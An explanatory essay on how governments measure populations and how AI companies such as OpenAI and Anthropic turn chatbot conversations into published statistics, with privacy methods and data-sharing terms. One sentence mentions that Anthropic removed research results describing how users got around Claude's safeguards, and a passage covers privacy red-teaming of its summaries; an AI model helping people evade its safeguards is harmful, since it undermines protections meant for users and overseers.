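# When private firms know more about a population than its government does

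## How governments came to know their populations

Governments use what they know about people and businesses to tax, plan and regulate. For roughly two centuries, most of that knowledge has come from public bodies: census offices, survey interviewers, registrars of births and deaths, and tax inspectors. Private firms now hold records that are often faster and more detailed than the official ones. A payroll processor learns of a round of layoffs as soon as the wages stop. A credit bureau follows a household's debts from month to month. Companies that run AI chatbots hold usage data, or records of how people use a product, which in their case include the text of conversations about work, health and money. When such firms know more about a population than its government does, the government has to decide whether to gather the data itself, require the firms by law to share them, take what the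 firms offer or sell, or leave the data where they are.

Statistical capacity is a government's ability to collect, process and publish reliable information about its population and economy. Governments usually publish this information as official statistics, which a public statistical office produces under published methods and confidentiality rules. The most important of those rules, statistical confidentiality, forbids anyone from using data collected for statistics against the person or firm they describe.

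### Censuses, surveys, registers and files

Rulers have ordered counts of their people for taxes and armies since Babylonian times, but the modern census dates from the late eighteenth and nineteenth centuries and requires much more of the state. *The Lay of the Land* (Brambor, Goenaga and colleagues, 2016), a conference draft on how states gather information, lists seven features of the modern census: the law requires people to answer, the territory has defined borders, the count includes everyone, each person has a separate record, the count refers to one date or a short period, it recurs at regular intervals, and the census office publishes summary results.

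Most countries can afford a census only every five or ten years, so in between they survey a sample. A small random sample can describe millions of people because groups such as renters, pensioners and jobseekers tend to appear in it in the same proportions as in the whole country. The likely sampling error depends almost entirely on how many people answer and hardly at all on the size of the population, so 1,000 answers are about as informative in India as in Luxembourg. For a share *p* estimated from *n* random answers, the usual 95 per cent margin is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), or three percentage points either way for 1,000 answers and a share near one half.

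The US unemployment rate comes from a survey of this sort, the Current Population Survey. Each month Census Bureau interviewers try to reach about 60,000 randomly selected households on behalf of the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which publishes the country's jobs and price figures. According to BLS's *CPS Response Rates*, each household gets eight interviews over sixteen months, the first normally in person and most of the others by telephone, with questions about what each member did in one particular week.

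A civil register records births, marriages and deaths as they happen. A population register lists every resident with a current address, which officials update when somebody moves. Denmark's registers are complete enough that the country has drawn its censuses from them, without questionnaires, since 1981. Britain abolished its wartime population register in 1952 and the United States has never had one, so both rely more on surveys.

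Administrative data, finally, are records that a government holds because it runs something, such as tax returns or benefit files. Their main advantage is coverage. The monthly BLS survey of employers covers about 26 per cent of US employment, whereas the records of the states' unemployment insurance programmes cover about 97 per cent. BLS corrects the survey against those records once a year, according to *Federal Statistics* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office for Congress. But a file contains only what the programme needed to ask. Wage records show what people earned, but not whether people without a wage are looking for work, which is what distinguishes the unemployed from others without jobs. Only a survey can find that out, according to Brookings' *Why did people stop responding to federal economic surveys?*

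Firms keep administrative records as well. *Innovations in Federal Statistics* (National Academies, 2017) includes payroll documents and card purchases in this category, but warns that such data tend to be thin because firms record only what they need. The payroll processor ADP already publishes a monthly jobs estimate from its clients' records.

### Legibility

These methods all require fixed names, addresses, and agreed land boundaries, which societies lack when officials first try to record them. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James Scott used "legibility" for the extent to which officials have recorded a society in forms they can read and act on.

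Fixed surnames are one of Scott's main examples. In a village where everybody knows everybody, a first name with a father's name or a trade is enough to identify someone. A tax collector or recruiting officer from the capital cannot work from such names, because there may be thirty Johns, and last year's "John the miller" may be "John the carter" this year. States therefore pressed families to adopt surnames and keep them. In 1849 the Spanish governor of the Philippines, Narciso Clavería, ordered people to take permanent surnames from a printed catalogue. Officials distributed its pages town by town, and in some places nearly every family ended up with a surname beginning with the same letter.

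Governments used land maps to identify property, much as they used surnames to identify people. A cadastral map shows each plot's boundaries and owner, so an official who has never seen the place can calculate the tax. Scott stressed how much these maps leave out. In many villages, rights over land overlapped: one family ploughed a strip, others grazed animals on it after the harvest, and others gathered wood at its edge. The map recorded only one owner per plot, and because courts and tax offices worked from the map, that person gradually became the owner in fact. Measurement can also change what people do. France once taxed houses by the number of doors and windows, which an inspector could count from the street, and Scott describes peasants building and altering their houses to have as few openings as possible.

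What a government needs to know depends on what it is trying to do. Taxation requires facts about particular people. An income tax is workable when the tax office can find out what each person earned, so most tax systems rely on third-party reporting, which legally requires employers and banks to report what they have paid.

Planning requires totals and rates. In 1934 and 1935 President Roosevelt's Committee on Economic Security designed the US system of unemployment insurance without a count of the unemployed, although the cost of such a scheme depends on how many people will claim. The committee described the data as "so incomplete that it is necessary to resort to estimates".

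Oversight is also difficult because the party under supervision usually holds the facts and can arrange them. US national banks at first reported their balance sheets on dates fixed by law, which gave them time to tidy their books. In 1869 Congress allowed the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervised the banks, to demand figures for a past date of his choice. The banks still wrote the reports, but they could no longer prepare for the reporting date.

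Legibility can be dangerous because a list of residents makes people easy to find for whoever controls the list. During the Second World War, the German occupiers of the Netherlands used population registers to find Jews.

### How much states can know

For a long time, scholars had no good cross-country measure of how well governments knew their populations. *The Lay of the Land* (Brambor, Goenaga and colleagues, 2020) introduced an index of "information capacity", a concept closely related to statistical capacity, for 85 states from 1789 to the present. The index combines five institutions: a regular and reliable census, the regular release of statistical yearbooks, a civil register, a population register, and a government agency that processes statistical information.

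The index combines the five institutions using item response theory, a technique from educational testing. Examiners use it to infer a pupil's ability from their right and wrong answers, accounting for how hard each question is and how well it separates strong pupils from weak ones. Here a state in a given year is treated as the pupil and the institutions as the questions.

Brambor and colleagues count institutions instead of results because a measure that includes an outcome cannot help to explain that outcome. Many older measures of state capacity include outcomes such as tax revenue, crime rates or vaccination rates. In their draft, they treat capacity as the strength of the causal link between a policy and the change in people's behaviour it is meant to produce. Researchers can only estimate that link, but they can count the resources that strengthen it. Brambor and colleagues regard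 reliable information as the most general of these resources because nearly every state activity draws on it.

The 85 states are those with more than 250,000 inhabitants that were sovereign before 1900 and match a present-day country, plus a few additions such as British India and five small German principalities. Most countries that gained independence after 1945 are therefore missing, and the findings may not apply to them.

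Information capacity rose in most places over the two centuries. Extending the suffrage was associated with higher information capacity, but increasing political competition was not. This differs from the findings of earlier research on democracy and states' ability to tax, and Brambor and colleagues conclude that different parts of state capacity have different histories. The association does not show which came first. A government that extends the vote has more people to register and serve, and so more reason to count them, but a country that already counts its people may also find a wide suffrage easier to run. Some historical evidence supports the idea that citizens wanted the figures as much as rulers did. The purpose of the US census of 1790 was to divide seats in Congress fairly among the states, and many supporters of a British census in the early nineteenth century distrusted the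 government and thought published statistics would help to keep it honest.

An index of institutions can show that a census office exists and publishes on schedule, but not whether people answer its questions accurately, or at all. The political scientists Melissa Lee and Nan Zhang measured legibility by how accurately national censuses since 1960 recorded people's ages. Their measure reflects the quality of the information more directly, but it covers a much shorter period.

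### When others held the records

States acquired these institutions slowly, and in the meantime they depended on whoever already had the information. Tax farmers are the oldest case. A ruler who lacked officials in the provinces sold the right to collect a tax to private financiers, who paid an agreed sum and kept whatever they collected above it. Rome did this, and so did the French crown, which by the eighteenth century leased its salt and tobacco monopolies and many of its customs duties to a single company, the *Ferme générale*. The company knew from its ledgers what the taxes yielded, while the crown had a much rougher idea when it negotiated the price of the next lease. Economists use the term "information rent" for the extra profit a firm makes because it knows something the authority does not.

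The English crown took the customs back from tax farmers in 1671 and the excise, a tax on beer and other goods, in 1683, and had salaried officials collect both. France kept tax farming until the Revolution, when the National Assembly abolished the *Ferme générale* in 1791. Three years later, a revolutionary court sent 28 of the former farmers to the guillotine, including the chemist Antoine Lavoisier.

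In 1538 Thomas Cromwell, Henry VIII's chief minister, ordered every English parish to record its baptisms, weddings and burials. For three centuries these records were the closest thing England had to a register of its population. But they covered the Church of England's own people, so as more families worshipped elsewhere, more births went unrecorded. Parliament created a civil register, which began operating in 1837. Revolutionary France had already transferred its parish registers to the town halls in 1792.

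Sweden relied on the church to count its population. In its count of 1749, usually regarded as the first modern census of a populous country, the clergy filled in tables from their registers and sent them to the government. Some historians doubt that this was a census because nobody went door to door, but Brambor and colleagues accept it because the parishes recorded every individual. They reject the Danish count of 1769 because its parishes sent only totals. The Swedish church kept the population register until 1991, when the tax office took over.

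Life insurers kept control of their records, and the British government once lost money because it knew too little about mortality. When it began selling life annuities to the public in 1808, it had no mortality table of its own, so it set prices from the Northampton table, which insurers used. Richard Price, a minister and mathematician who advised an early insurance society, had compiled the table from burials in a single town, and it made lives look shorter than they were. The error benefited life insurers because it led to higher premiums, but it hurt the government, which had to pay annuitants until they died. The losses continued until the Treasury's actuary, John Finlaison, produced better tables in 1829 from the records of the government's own annuitants.

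The new civil register made public life tables for the whole country possible after 1837, but insurers continued to keep their own. British insurers still pool their mortality records through a body owned by the actuarial profession. The two sets of tables can coexist because they describe different people. People who buy life insurance tend to be richer and healthier than those who do not, so applying an insurer's table to the whole nation would introduce selection bias, the error that arises when the people in a dataset differ from the population it is taken to describe.

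Unemployment figures went through a similar stage much later. Between 1873 and 1933 the United States had six major depressions but no regular count of people out of work, according to Zócalo Public Square's *It Took Six Major Depressions and a Lot of Out-of-Work Americans*. In the mid-1930s the only monthly estimates came from the American Federation of Labor, a trade union federation, and the National Industrial Conference Board, a business body. Both started from the 1930 census, but the Committee on Economic Security noted that their estimates differed because they defined unemployment differently and made different guesses about how many new workers had entered industry since then. The federal government began its own monthly household survey in 1940. Economists at the Richmond Fed compared the older census, industry and state figures with the later survey and concluded that the Depression-era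 swings in unemployment may have been smaller than people generally believe.

### The strain on official surveys

The household survey settled the argument over unemployment because it had one public definition and a random sample. The theory of random sampling assumes that the people selected will answer, but fewer and fewer do. Between 2015 and 2025, according to GAO, the response rate fell from 87 to 69 per cent for the US household survey and from 62 to 42 per cent for the employer survey. *USDA data shortcomings create ‘circular problem’ for farmers* (Yarrow, 2026) reports that only 37.6 per cent of farmers answered the Agriculture Department's annual survey of planting plans in March 2026, the lowest rate on record. BLS lists privacy concerns, difficulty in making contact and people being unavailable as the main reasons households don't respond.

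Nonresponse shrinks the sample, which makes the estimates less precise. According to figures from Brookings, an unemployment rate of 4.3 per cent already means something between 4.0 and 4.6 per cent, with 90 per cent probability. Until April 2025, BLS required the survey to be precise enough to distinguish a monthly change of 0.2 percentage points in the unemployment rate from chance. The threshold is now 0.3 points. Smaller samples also provide less detail. For example, BLS no longer publishes a figure for jobs in breakfast cereal factories from its employer survey.

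Bias is the more serious worry, and a low response rate is a poor guide to it. If the people who don't respond resemble those who do, the estimate is still right on average. Studies by Census Bureau and BLS staff found little bias in the unemployment rate at the start of the pandemic, though GAO points out that the studies it reviewed did not look past 2021. But researchers who linked the household survey to tax records found that it began to overstate incomes in 2020, and the Census Bureau issued corrected weights.

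Britain is a severe case of falling survey participation. In the early 1990s more than eight in ten households selected for its Labour Force Survey took part, but by 2021 only about 30 per cent did at the first interview, according to *We don’t know how many people are unemployed* (Curtis, 2026), a critique by a British member of parliament. Counting later interviews too, the rate fell from 39 per cent in 2019 to 13 per cent in 2023, according to City AM's *New labour force survey could be delayed to 2027 amid falling participation*. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) suspended publication of the survey's figures from October 2023 to February 2024, and the statistics lost their official accreditation.

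More interviewers, better incentives and a bigger list of addresses have since brought the dataset back to about 80,000 people, not far below its size before the pandemic. The response rate has recovered much less. It was 25.5 per cent in the first quarter of 2026, when ONS recorded outright refusals from more than four in ten eligible households. Drawing more addresses restores precision but does not correct for differences between the people who answer and those who refuse.

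To measure that difference, ONS linked the survey to the wage records that employers send to the tax office. *Building a clearer picture of the labour market* (McKeown and Ayoubkhani, 2026) reports that, by this method, the published employment rate was 0.8 percentage points too low at the beginning of 2024, equivalent to roughly a third of a million people of working age. At the peak of the pandemic the survey had instead overstated employment, and by 2025 the gap had nearly closed. Because the bias changes direction, no fixed correction will remove it, and any apparent trend in employment may partly reflect changes in who responds to the survey. The work is an early trial and ONS has not revised its official figures, but it shows how administrative data the government already held can improve a survey. The sources still disagree. In November 2026 the official unemployment rate fell to 4.6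 per cent while benefit claims rose and the payroll records showed 32,000 fewer employees. Beyond the Vote (2026) reports that the switch to a redesigned survey has slipped from November 2026 to 2027.

The American figures have also had political trouble. Early estimates from the employer survey change as late returns come in and again when BLS checks them against the insurance records. The first estimate of job growth for July 2023 was 187,000; later ones were 157,000, 236,000, 184,000 and 148,000. On 1 August 2025, after BLS published a weak jobs report with large downward revisions to the two previous months, President Trump dismissed its commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, and accused her of rigging the data. Axios' *Labor Department taps tech giants for AI jobs data* notes that there was no evidence for the charge. Economists across the political spectrum warned that such interference could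 undermine confidence in the figures. The Senate confirmed Brett Matsumoto, a longtime BLS economist, as the next commissioner a year later.

Two months after the dismissal, the federal government shut down for lack of a budget. Interviewers did not carry out the October 2025 household survey, so the United States has no unemployment rate for that month. The September and November figures came out late. The Census Bureau also sent no advance letters to the households due to start the survey in October and November. The response rate fell to 64 per cent in November, almost five points lower than in September.

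By February 2026 the survey's response rate appeared to be back on its previous, declining trend. *More than Missing Data* (Miller and Pitts, 2026), an analysis from the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, found that households that had joined the survey before the shutdown were responding more often than the trend predicted. This masked lower response among households that joined afterwards, which fell below the trend in twelve of thirteen measurements. The last of the households that joined before the shutdown will leave the sample by January 2027.

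It is debatable how much all this has harmed the figures. Twelve of the fourteen experts GAO interviewed still considered the jobs report accurate enough for economic decisions, although GAO chose them for their range and does not present them as representative. The Economic Policy Institute's *Consequences of austerity* blames fifteen years of underinvestment, which the second Trump administration accelerated, and predicts that changes in the labour market will become harder to read in time. The acting labor secretary, Keith Sonderling, also acknowledged a gap, telling Axios in August 2026 that "the government does not have the data." By then his department had signed agreements with a number of technology companies, and it named OpenAI, Google, Meta and Amazon among those sharing data on how businesses use AI.

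## What AI companies can see and how they turn it into statistics

OpenAI and Google have such data to share because every message to a chatbot passes through its provider's computers. ChatGPT alone has more than a billion users, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). OpenAI holds the text and time of each message, the country it came from, the type of account, and often a first name and an age declared by the user. Google's customers also upload photographs of themselves and their families for its Gemini chatbot to edit.

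Older commercial data mostly record transactions. A payroll file shows that an employer stopped paying somebody, and a card statement shows a purchase at a pharmacy, but neither gives the reason. People often tell a chatbot the reason because they want help. They ask how to word a resignation letter, whether to see a doctor about a lump, or what happens if they miss a mortgage payment. Employers, hospitals and courts may have no record of the matter yet, and may never have one if the person decides not to act.

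Anthropic (2026), the company behind the Claude chatbot, found in its June report on usage that conversations about starting a business are most common on Saturdays and Sundays. A business register records founders only when they file, so it misses those who give up before then. On 14 April, the day before the US tax deadline, conversations about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. Tax officials receive the finished returns, but Anthropic could find out what confused people while they were filling them in. According to Anthropic (2026), Stanford researchers analysed about 250,000 Claude conversations and found that in more than half of them, people handed over work that affects others or is hard to undo. People were most likely to do this when they wanted professional guidance, particularly on legal or financial questions.

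Still, a message is weak evidence about the person who typed it. People write fiction, ask on behalf of relatives and ask hypothetical questions. The company rarely learns what happened next, such as whether a user sent a resignation letter they drafted. Payroll records, by contrast, show that the job ended but not why.

### From conversations to figures

In February 2026, OpenAI launched OpenAI Signals, a public dataset on ChatGPT use. The instructions and formulas it published for the first release are the clearest account of how a company turns messages into statistics.

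OpenAI began by sampling 100,000 messages from each month between July 2024 and December 2025. It included only individual accounts and left out people who had declared an age under 18 or had refused to let the company train its models on their messages. Its logging systems changed during the period, so the sample had too many messages from some days and too few from others. OpenAI corrected for this by giving each message a weight of at most 1.5.

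Software then strips out names and other identifying details, and a language model labels each message so that no employee has to read it. For one label, the model receives the user's latest message, with the earlier ones as context, and answers 1 or 0 to indicate whether it is likely to be part of somebody's work. The instruction gives a request to rewrite a complaint to human resources as an example of work, and a question about whether ice reduces pimples as an example of something that isn't. A second label sorts messages into asking for information, getting the chatbot to do something, and expressing something. A third assigns a topic. Each label is in effect a survey question that the model answers for the user, so its wording affects the result.

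Fixed labels can only capture what someone thought to look for, so Anthropic also uses a tool, first called Clio and now Anthropic Insights, that derives categories from the conversations themselves. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. A model writes a short summary of each conversation, leaving out private details. Software converts each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. An algorithm called k-means then groups the summaries around a chosen number of central points. A model reads some of the summaries in each group and writes a title and description. A model then removes any group whose description still contains private information. Staff receive the titles, descriptions and counts. Processing 100,000 conversations this way cost about $49.

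To test Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they already knew. Clio put 94 per cent of them in the right broad category, against 5 per cent for random guessing. The test covered only topics, and Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that nobody validated the original tool on judgements about users' feelings or the chatbot's behaviour. A model that has to answer a question about every conversation will do so even when the evidence is weak. The appendix gives a hypothetical example from a study of attitudes to running, in which the model records that someone dislikes running because they asked for book recommendations, inferring that they prefer sitting still. Two runs on the same conversations also produce different groups, so Anthropic advises researchers to use fixed categories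 to measure how common something is.

Such errors are hard to catch because nobody is allowed to read the conversations to check. When Anthropic let outside researchers use the tool in 2026, it withheld one full set of results from a team at Oxford because staff strongly suspected that a badly worded question had produced misleading descriptions.

Small groups are a privacy risk even without names, since a description of three people may identify them. Anthropic discards any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people use Gemini's image tools, excludes groups of fewer than 50 conversations. But a reader can sometimes recover a missing number by subtraction. If a table sorts 100 conversations into low, medium and high frustration, and shows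 70 as low and 29 as medium, the remaining one must be high.

Anthropic also tested deliberate attacks, giving privacy researchers at Imperial College London two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credit to try to identify anyone from the groups it planned to publish. They identified no users but connected one group to a popular open-source program. As a result, Anthropic plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially. *Clio*'s protections depend on tests like this one, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) studies how to extract private information from summaries of the same type.

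### Adding noise

Tamkin and colleagues offered no mathematical guarantee of privacy because Clio's output is free text. Counts are easier to protect with differential privacy, which adds calibrated random noise to published figures so that nobody can confidently infer from them whether a particular person's information is in the data.

The formal definition compares two datasets, *D* and *D′*, that are identical except that one of them contains an extra record. A procedure *M* satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every set of possible results *S*,

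Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + δ.

The published results must be nearly as likely without any one record as with it. A smaller ε makes this guarantee stronger. OpenAI chose ε = 2 for Signals, so including a given message can make any result at most about 7.4 (e²) times as likely, apart from a tiny allowance, δ.

To decide how much noise this requires, OpenAI first works out how far one message could change its tables. A message can appear in up to 21 of them, in one cell each, with a weight of at most 1.5. The maximum combined change, Δ, is therefore 1.5 × √21, or about 6.87. The noise comes from a bell curve centred on zero, and its standard deviation σ has to satisfy

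Φ(Δ/2σ − εσ/Δ) − e^ε × Φ(−Δ/2σ − εσ/Δ) ≤ δ,

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal curve. With ε = 2 and δ set for illustration at one in 100,000, the smallest σ that works is about 14. In other words, the procedure typically shifts each count by a dozen messages or so.

Suppose the noise adds 9 to one count and subtracts 12 from another. The table shows the effect of those two shifts on invented counts for a whole month's sample and for a small group within it.

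| | Work messages | Other messages | True work share | Counts after noise | Published work share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sample | 42,300 | 57,700 | 42.3% | 42,309 and 57,688 | 42.3% |
| Small group | 12 | 28 | 30.0% | 21 and 16 | 56.8% |

For the whole sample, the noise is too small to change the rounded figure and matters much less than ordinary sampling error, which is about 0.3 percentage points either way. For the small group, the noise makes the published figure useless. OpenAI adds less noise than this example does, because outsiders cannot know whether a given message was in the sample, and that uncertainty already protects people. It also publishes figures only for sufficiently large groups. But the trade-off between privacy and accuracy remains, and it is worst for small places and rare activities.

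OpenAI's guarantee also covers a single message, but people usually send many. The bound loosens with each additional message, so for ten messages from one person it is ε = 20, which guarantees almost no privacy. The sampling helps here as well, because 100,000 messages can include at most about one in 10,000 of a billion users.

Google has extended the method to written descriptions. *Urania* (2025) introduced a system that groups conversations under differential privacy and has a model describe each group from keywords common within it. Tucker-Ray and colleagues used it to sort 2.1 million Gemini conversations from early 2026 into about 800 groups, most often about social media trends. Their ε was at most 0.04 across all the results, so adding or removing any one conversation could change the likelihood of a result by only about 4 per cent.

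### What OpenAI and Anthropic publish

OpenAI (2026) described Signals as a complement to official statistics and promised quarterly updates. According to *Download data and methodology* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which accompanies version 3.0, anyone can download the data free and reuse them with attribution.

The August 2026 update covered the second quarter and was the first to show how people use ChatGPT by country. Requests involving images and other media were growing fastest, and made up 7.8 per cent of messages worldwide and more than a tenth in Brazil and Colombia. In France and Czechia, the share of messages from people aged 35 or over rose by more than ten percentage points in a year. People were more than twice as likely to have ChatGPT produce something for them at work as outside it. These figures cover only individual accounts, and OpenAI publishes data on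 organisations separately.

The files in the first release contained only shares and rankings. For instance, they showed which countries sent the most messages per head, but not how many messages each country sent. A statistical office could not convert these figures into numbers of people to combine with its own data.

Anthropic started its Economic Index a year before Signals. For the first edition, the company took about a million conversations from seven days and kept those about work, according to Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025). Later editions also used seven-day samples, but Anthropic now samples a small portion of conversations continuously and can follow them by the hour. An online dashboard shows usage by US state and occupation.

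In the June 2026 report, the personal share of conversations rose from around 35 per cent on weekdays to just under 50 per cent at weekends. Requests for recipes were 2.3 times as frequent at 6 p.m. as on average, and requests for advice on sleep peaked around 5 a.m. People most often got explanations from Claude (17 per cent of conversations), then documents and reports (15 per cent) and guidance (11 per cent). Anthropic matches work conversations to occupations and uses BLS data for those occupations' wages. At night and at weekends, work conversations shifted towards the tasks of better-paid jobs, though the company cannot tell whether the people asking held those jobs.

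For the same report, Anthropic surveyed users about their work and linked their answers to records of how they used Claude. After excluding infrequent users, it had about 9,700 respondents. More than a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work tasks within a year, and 10 per cent thought it likely or very likely that they would lose their own job. People who delegated whole tasks to Claude were more optimistic about their pay and job security than people who worked through tasks with it. Anthropic acknowledged that enthusiasts may delegate more. The respondents also do not represent workers in general. But the linked data let Anthropic compare what people said with what they did, which few opinion surveys can do.

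The company has since studied particular professions. In November 2026 it published an analysis of 207,049 Claude sessions by researchers, 33.7 per cent of which were for data analysis, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis*.

OpenAI linked data in a different way to study whether AI leads people to do work outside their own occupation. In *Work at the Frontier*, Chin and Richmond (2026) analysed more than 800,000 work-related messages from the individual accounts of US users. They knew the users' occupations because these people had also signed up for ChatGPT Business, OpenAI's workplace product, and entered a department and role.

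A model matched each message to an activity in O*NET, the US Labor Department's database of what each occupation involves. Chin and Richmond then compared that activity with the user's stated job, across eight occupational groups such as design, finance and law. They classified 61.5 per cent of messages as generic because they involved tasks common to most jobs, such as writing emails. Another 21.8 per cent belonged to the user's own occupation and 16.8 per cent to a different one. Of the messages specific to an occupation, 43.5 per cent therefore concerned an occupation other than the user's. The proportion was 77 per cent for people in customer support and 75 per cent for designers. Messages about another occupation's work most often concerned marketing and engineering.

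These percentages depend on where Chin and Richmond drew the boundaries of a job. They counted an activity as part of the user's occupation if O*NET listed it or if its embedding had a similarity score of at least 0.80 with that of a listed activity. A higher threshold would have counted more messages as outside the user's occupation. The study also does not compare these messages with the same people's work before they had AI. A designer who now asks ChatGPT for help with advertising copy may have written such copy for years. Chin and Richmond say they could not observe whether anyone used the output, how good it was, or whether a specialist checked it.

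Even so, the study measured something that official sources are slow to record. O*NET describes how employers have divided work in the past, and an individual can start doing part of a colleague's job long before anyone rewrites the job description. Chin and Richmond expect measures that rely on existing descriptions to become less accurate as people's work changes.

### An estimate of suicidal intent

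In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's active users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (ABC7 Bay Area, 2025) applied this rate to the 800 million weekly users the company had announced that month, which gives about 1.2 million people. Health agencies count deaths and hospital visits, and some ask about suicidal thoughts in surveys, but none could have counted the people who raised the subject privately in a given week, many of whom may have told nobody else.

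OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) outlines the method. Staff wrote detailed guides to what such conversations look like, and outside clinicians reviewed them. OpenAI used these guides to detect the conversations in real traffic and estimate how common they were. It estimated that 0.07 per cent of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15 per cent showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The categories overlap, so adding the figures would count some people twice.

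The main difficulty is that these conversations are rare. When nearly everybody is unaffected, even a very low rate of false alarms can produce a large share of the total. If the system wrongly flagged one user in a thousand, false alarms alone would account for about two-thirds of the 0.15% estimate. Missed cases would lower the estimate. OpenAI acknowledged that it had to accept some false alarms to find enough real cases, but it did not publish the error rates with the estimate. It said that the numbers might change materially as its methods improved, and that later figures might not be comparable.

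The estimate is therefore most useful for its scale. Even if it were ten times too high, the number of people would still be above 100,000 a week. It cannot show whether suicidal intent is becoming more common, whether ChatGPT eases or worsens such intent, or how many of these people were in immediate danger.

### Who decides what to publish

OpenAI released the suicide estimate in an announcement about model improvements that it said had reduced unsatisfactory responses on such subjects by 65 to 80 per cent. It chose the definition, the method and the release date. None of the 24 sets of figures behind the first Signals release covered mental health. If the share of users in distress had doubled by the following spring, the public would not have found out unless OpenAI disclosed it.

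No outside authority sets a publication schedule for these data, and the companies have reasons to hold some of them back. Tamkin and colleagues, who worked at Anthropic, noted in 2024 that providers face competitive pressure to keep usage data private even when releasing them would serve the public, because rivals could learn about their customers from them. *Grounding AI Policy*, published the same year by the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group in Washington, recommended that companies publish reports on how people use their products, build tools for users to donate their own data to researchers, and try larger data-sharing programmes with academics.

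Anthropic tried such a programme in 2026 with laboratories at Stanford and Oxford and with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Each team wrote its own questions, and Anthropic ran them on about 250,000 conversations per team. The researchers received group descriptions and counts but never saw the conversations. Under the contracts, Anthropic could review the work only for user privacy, accuracy, its own confidential information, and material that might help people break its rules. The teams could publish findings that embarrassed the company.

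Anthropic's staff still made the final decision on which results to hand over. They altered or removed between 1.8 and 3.3 per cent of the groups in each study and told the researchers why. These included descriptions of how users had got around Claude's safeguards. The company then published the exact results the researchers had received so that others could check the researchers' conclusions. Anthropic called the pilot slow and expensive, and by August it had not decided how far to expand it.

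OpenAI's equivalent is its Economic Research Exchange, announced in June (OpenAI, 2026). Economists propose projects lasting two to twelve months, and the company chooses among them partly by how well they fit its own research priorities. Each successful project receives a $25,000 grant and $7,500 a month for an assistant. Under the request for proposals (OpenAI, 2026), researchers who sign a non-disclosure agreement get access to "approved, privacy-safe product and usage data". The company will not share conversations "under any circumstances". Researchers design the study and analyse the data independently, but they must show OpenAI their intermediate findings and agree publication with it through a review process.

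The review covers accuracy, privacy, legal compliance and "appropriate context". "Appropriate context" is broader than anything in Anthropic's contracts. A company could use it to correct a misleading headline, or to delay an unwelcome result while the two sides argue over how to present it. Much will depend on the individual agreements, since OpenAI described the published terms as preliminary and not binding. OpenAI had chosen its first group of researchers by August.

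## The case for governments gathering the data or requiring it by law

OpenAI and Anthropic can set terms like these because outsiders cannot get the data any other way. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) notes that detailed records of chatbot conversations stay with researchers at the leading AI companies, so hardly anyone else can check the findings. Government statisticians are in much the same position. Some scholars conclude that governments have to gather the data they need themselves. Others think it matters little who keeps the records, as long as the law can make the keeper report them.

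### Public collection

In *Democracies need to collect data to work properly*, an extract from her 2020 book, the economist Julia Lane argues that elected officials need to know who the public are and where they live in order to share out money and services. The data have to cover everybody, because everybody has a claim on those services, including people whom no company wants as customers. Company data cover only the people a company deals with. Lane imagines a government that sends emergency supplies to the places with the most tweets, which would favour people who tweet and leave babies and many elderly people short.

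Lane is also concerned about who can afford information. A supermarket chain can pay analysts to study a town before opening a branch there. A family shop can't, but it can look up the town in the official figures for free. If the quality of those figures declines, she expects large businesses to gain power over small ones, and voters to lose their means of checking what a new tax or health law has done.

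Figures are also more useful if they mean the same thing from one decade to the next, and companies have little reason to ensure that. Axios' *The real trouble with the Fed's jobs data turmoil* makes this point about ADP, which suspended the Federal Reserve's access to its payroll data in 2025. ADP's main business is running payrolls for employers, so it can stop providing economic data if doing so starts to lose it clients.

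The demographer Edith Darin, in *Demographic figures at risk in the digital era* (2025), objects to outside estimates even when they are good. In 2020 fighting kept census-takers out of parts of north-eastern Burkina Faso. Darin estimated the population there from an office in Britain, using a statistical model, satellite imagery and data from a Canadian company, with money from the Gates Foundation. She doesn't say her figures were wrong, but it troubled her that nobody had met the people she counted and that their own government had not done the counting.

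Darin sees a census as an exchange. Early counts served only the ruler, and some rulers kept the results secret, but in democracies people who must answer also have the right to be taken into account when officials share out seats and money. Fifty-four national constitutions mention the census, and 32 of them link it to elections. People can also protest by refusing to be counted, as British suffragettes did in 1911 because the state denied them the vote. They cannot refuse when a government counts them by satellite. When census-takers could not enter the township of Soweto in 1991, South Africa's apartheid government used satellite images to obtain a number without the residents' cooperation.

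Darin also argues on economic grounds that digital technology has made population data rivalrous, meaning that one person's use leaves less for others, and excludable, meaning that an owner can keep others out. Published census tables are neither. A phone customer usually appears in only one operator's records, people who are tired of requests for information answer fewer surveys, and phone companies that once shared data for humanitarian projects now sell them, so each collector ends up with a fragment of the data. The claim about rivalry is weaker than the one about excludability, since copying a record does not use it up, but the response rates of official surveys show that people's patience with questions does run out.

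Public ownership does not guarantee any of these benefits. Between 2015 and 2019 Tanzania passed laws banning public challenges to official statistics, and President Trump dismissed the head of BLS after a weak jobs report. Lane's and Darin's arguments apply to an office that publishes its methods and can report unwelcome numbers.

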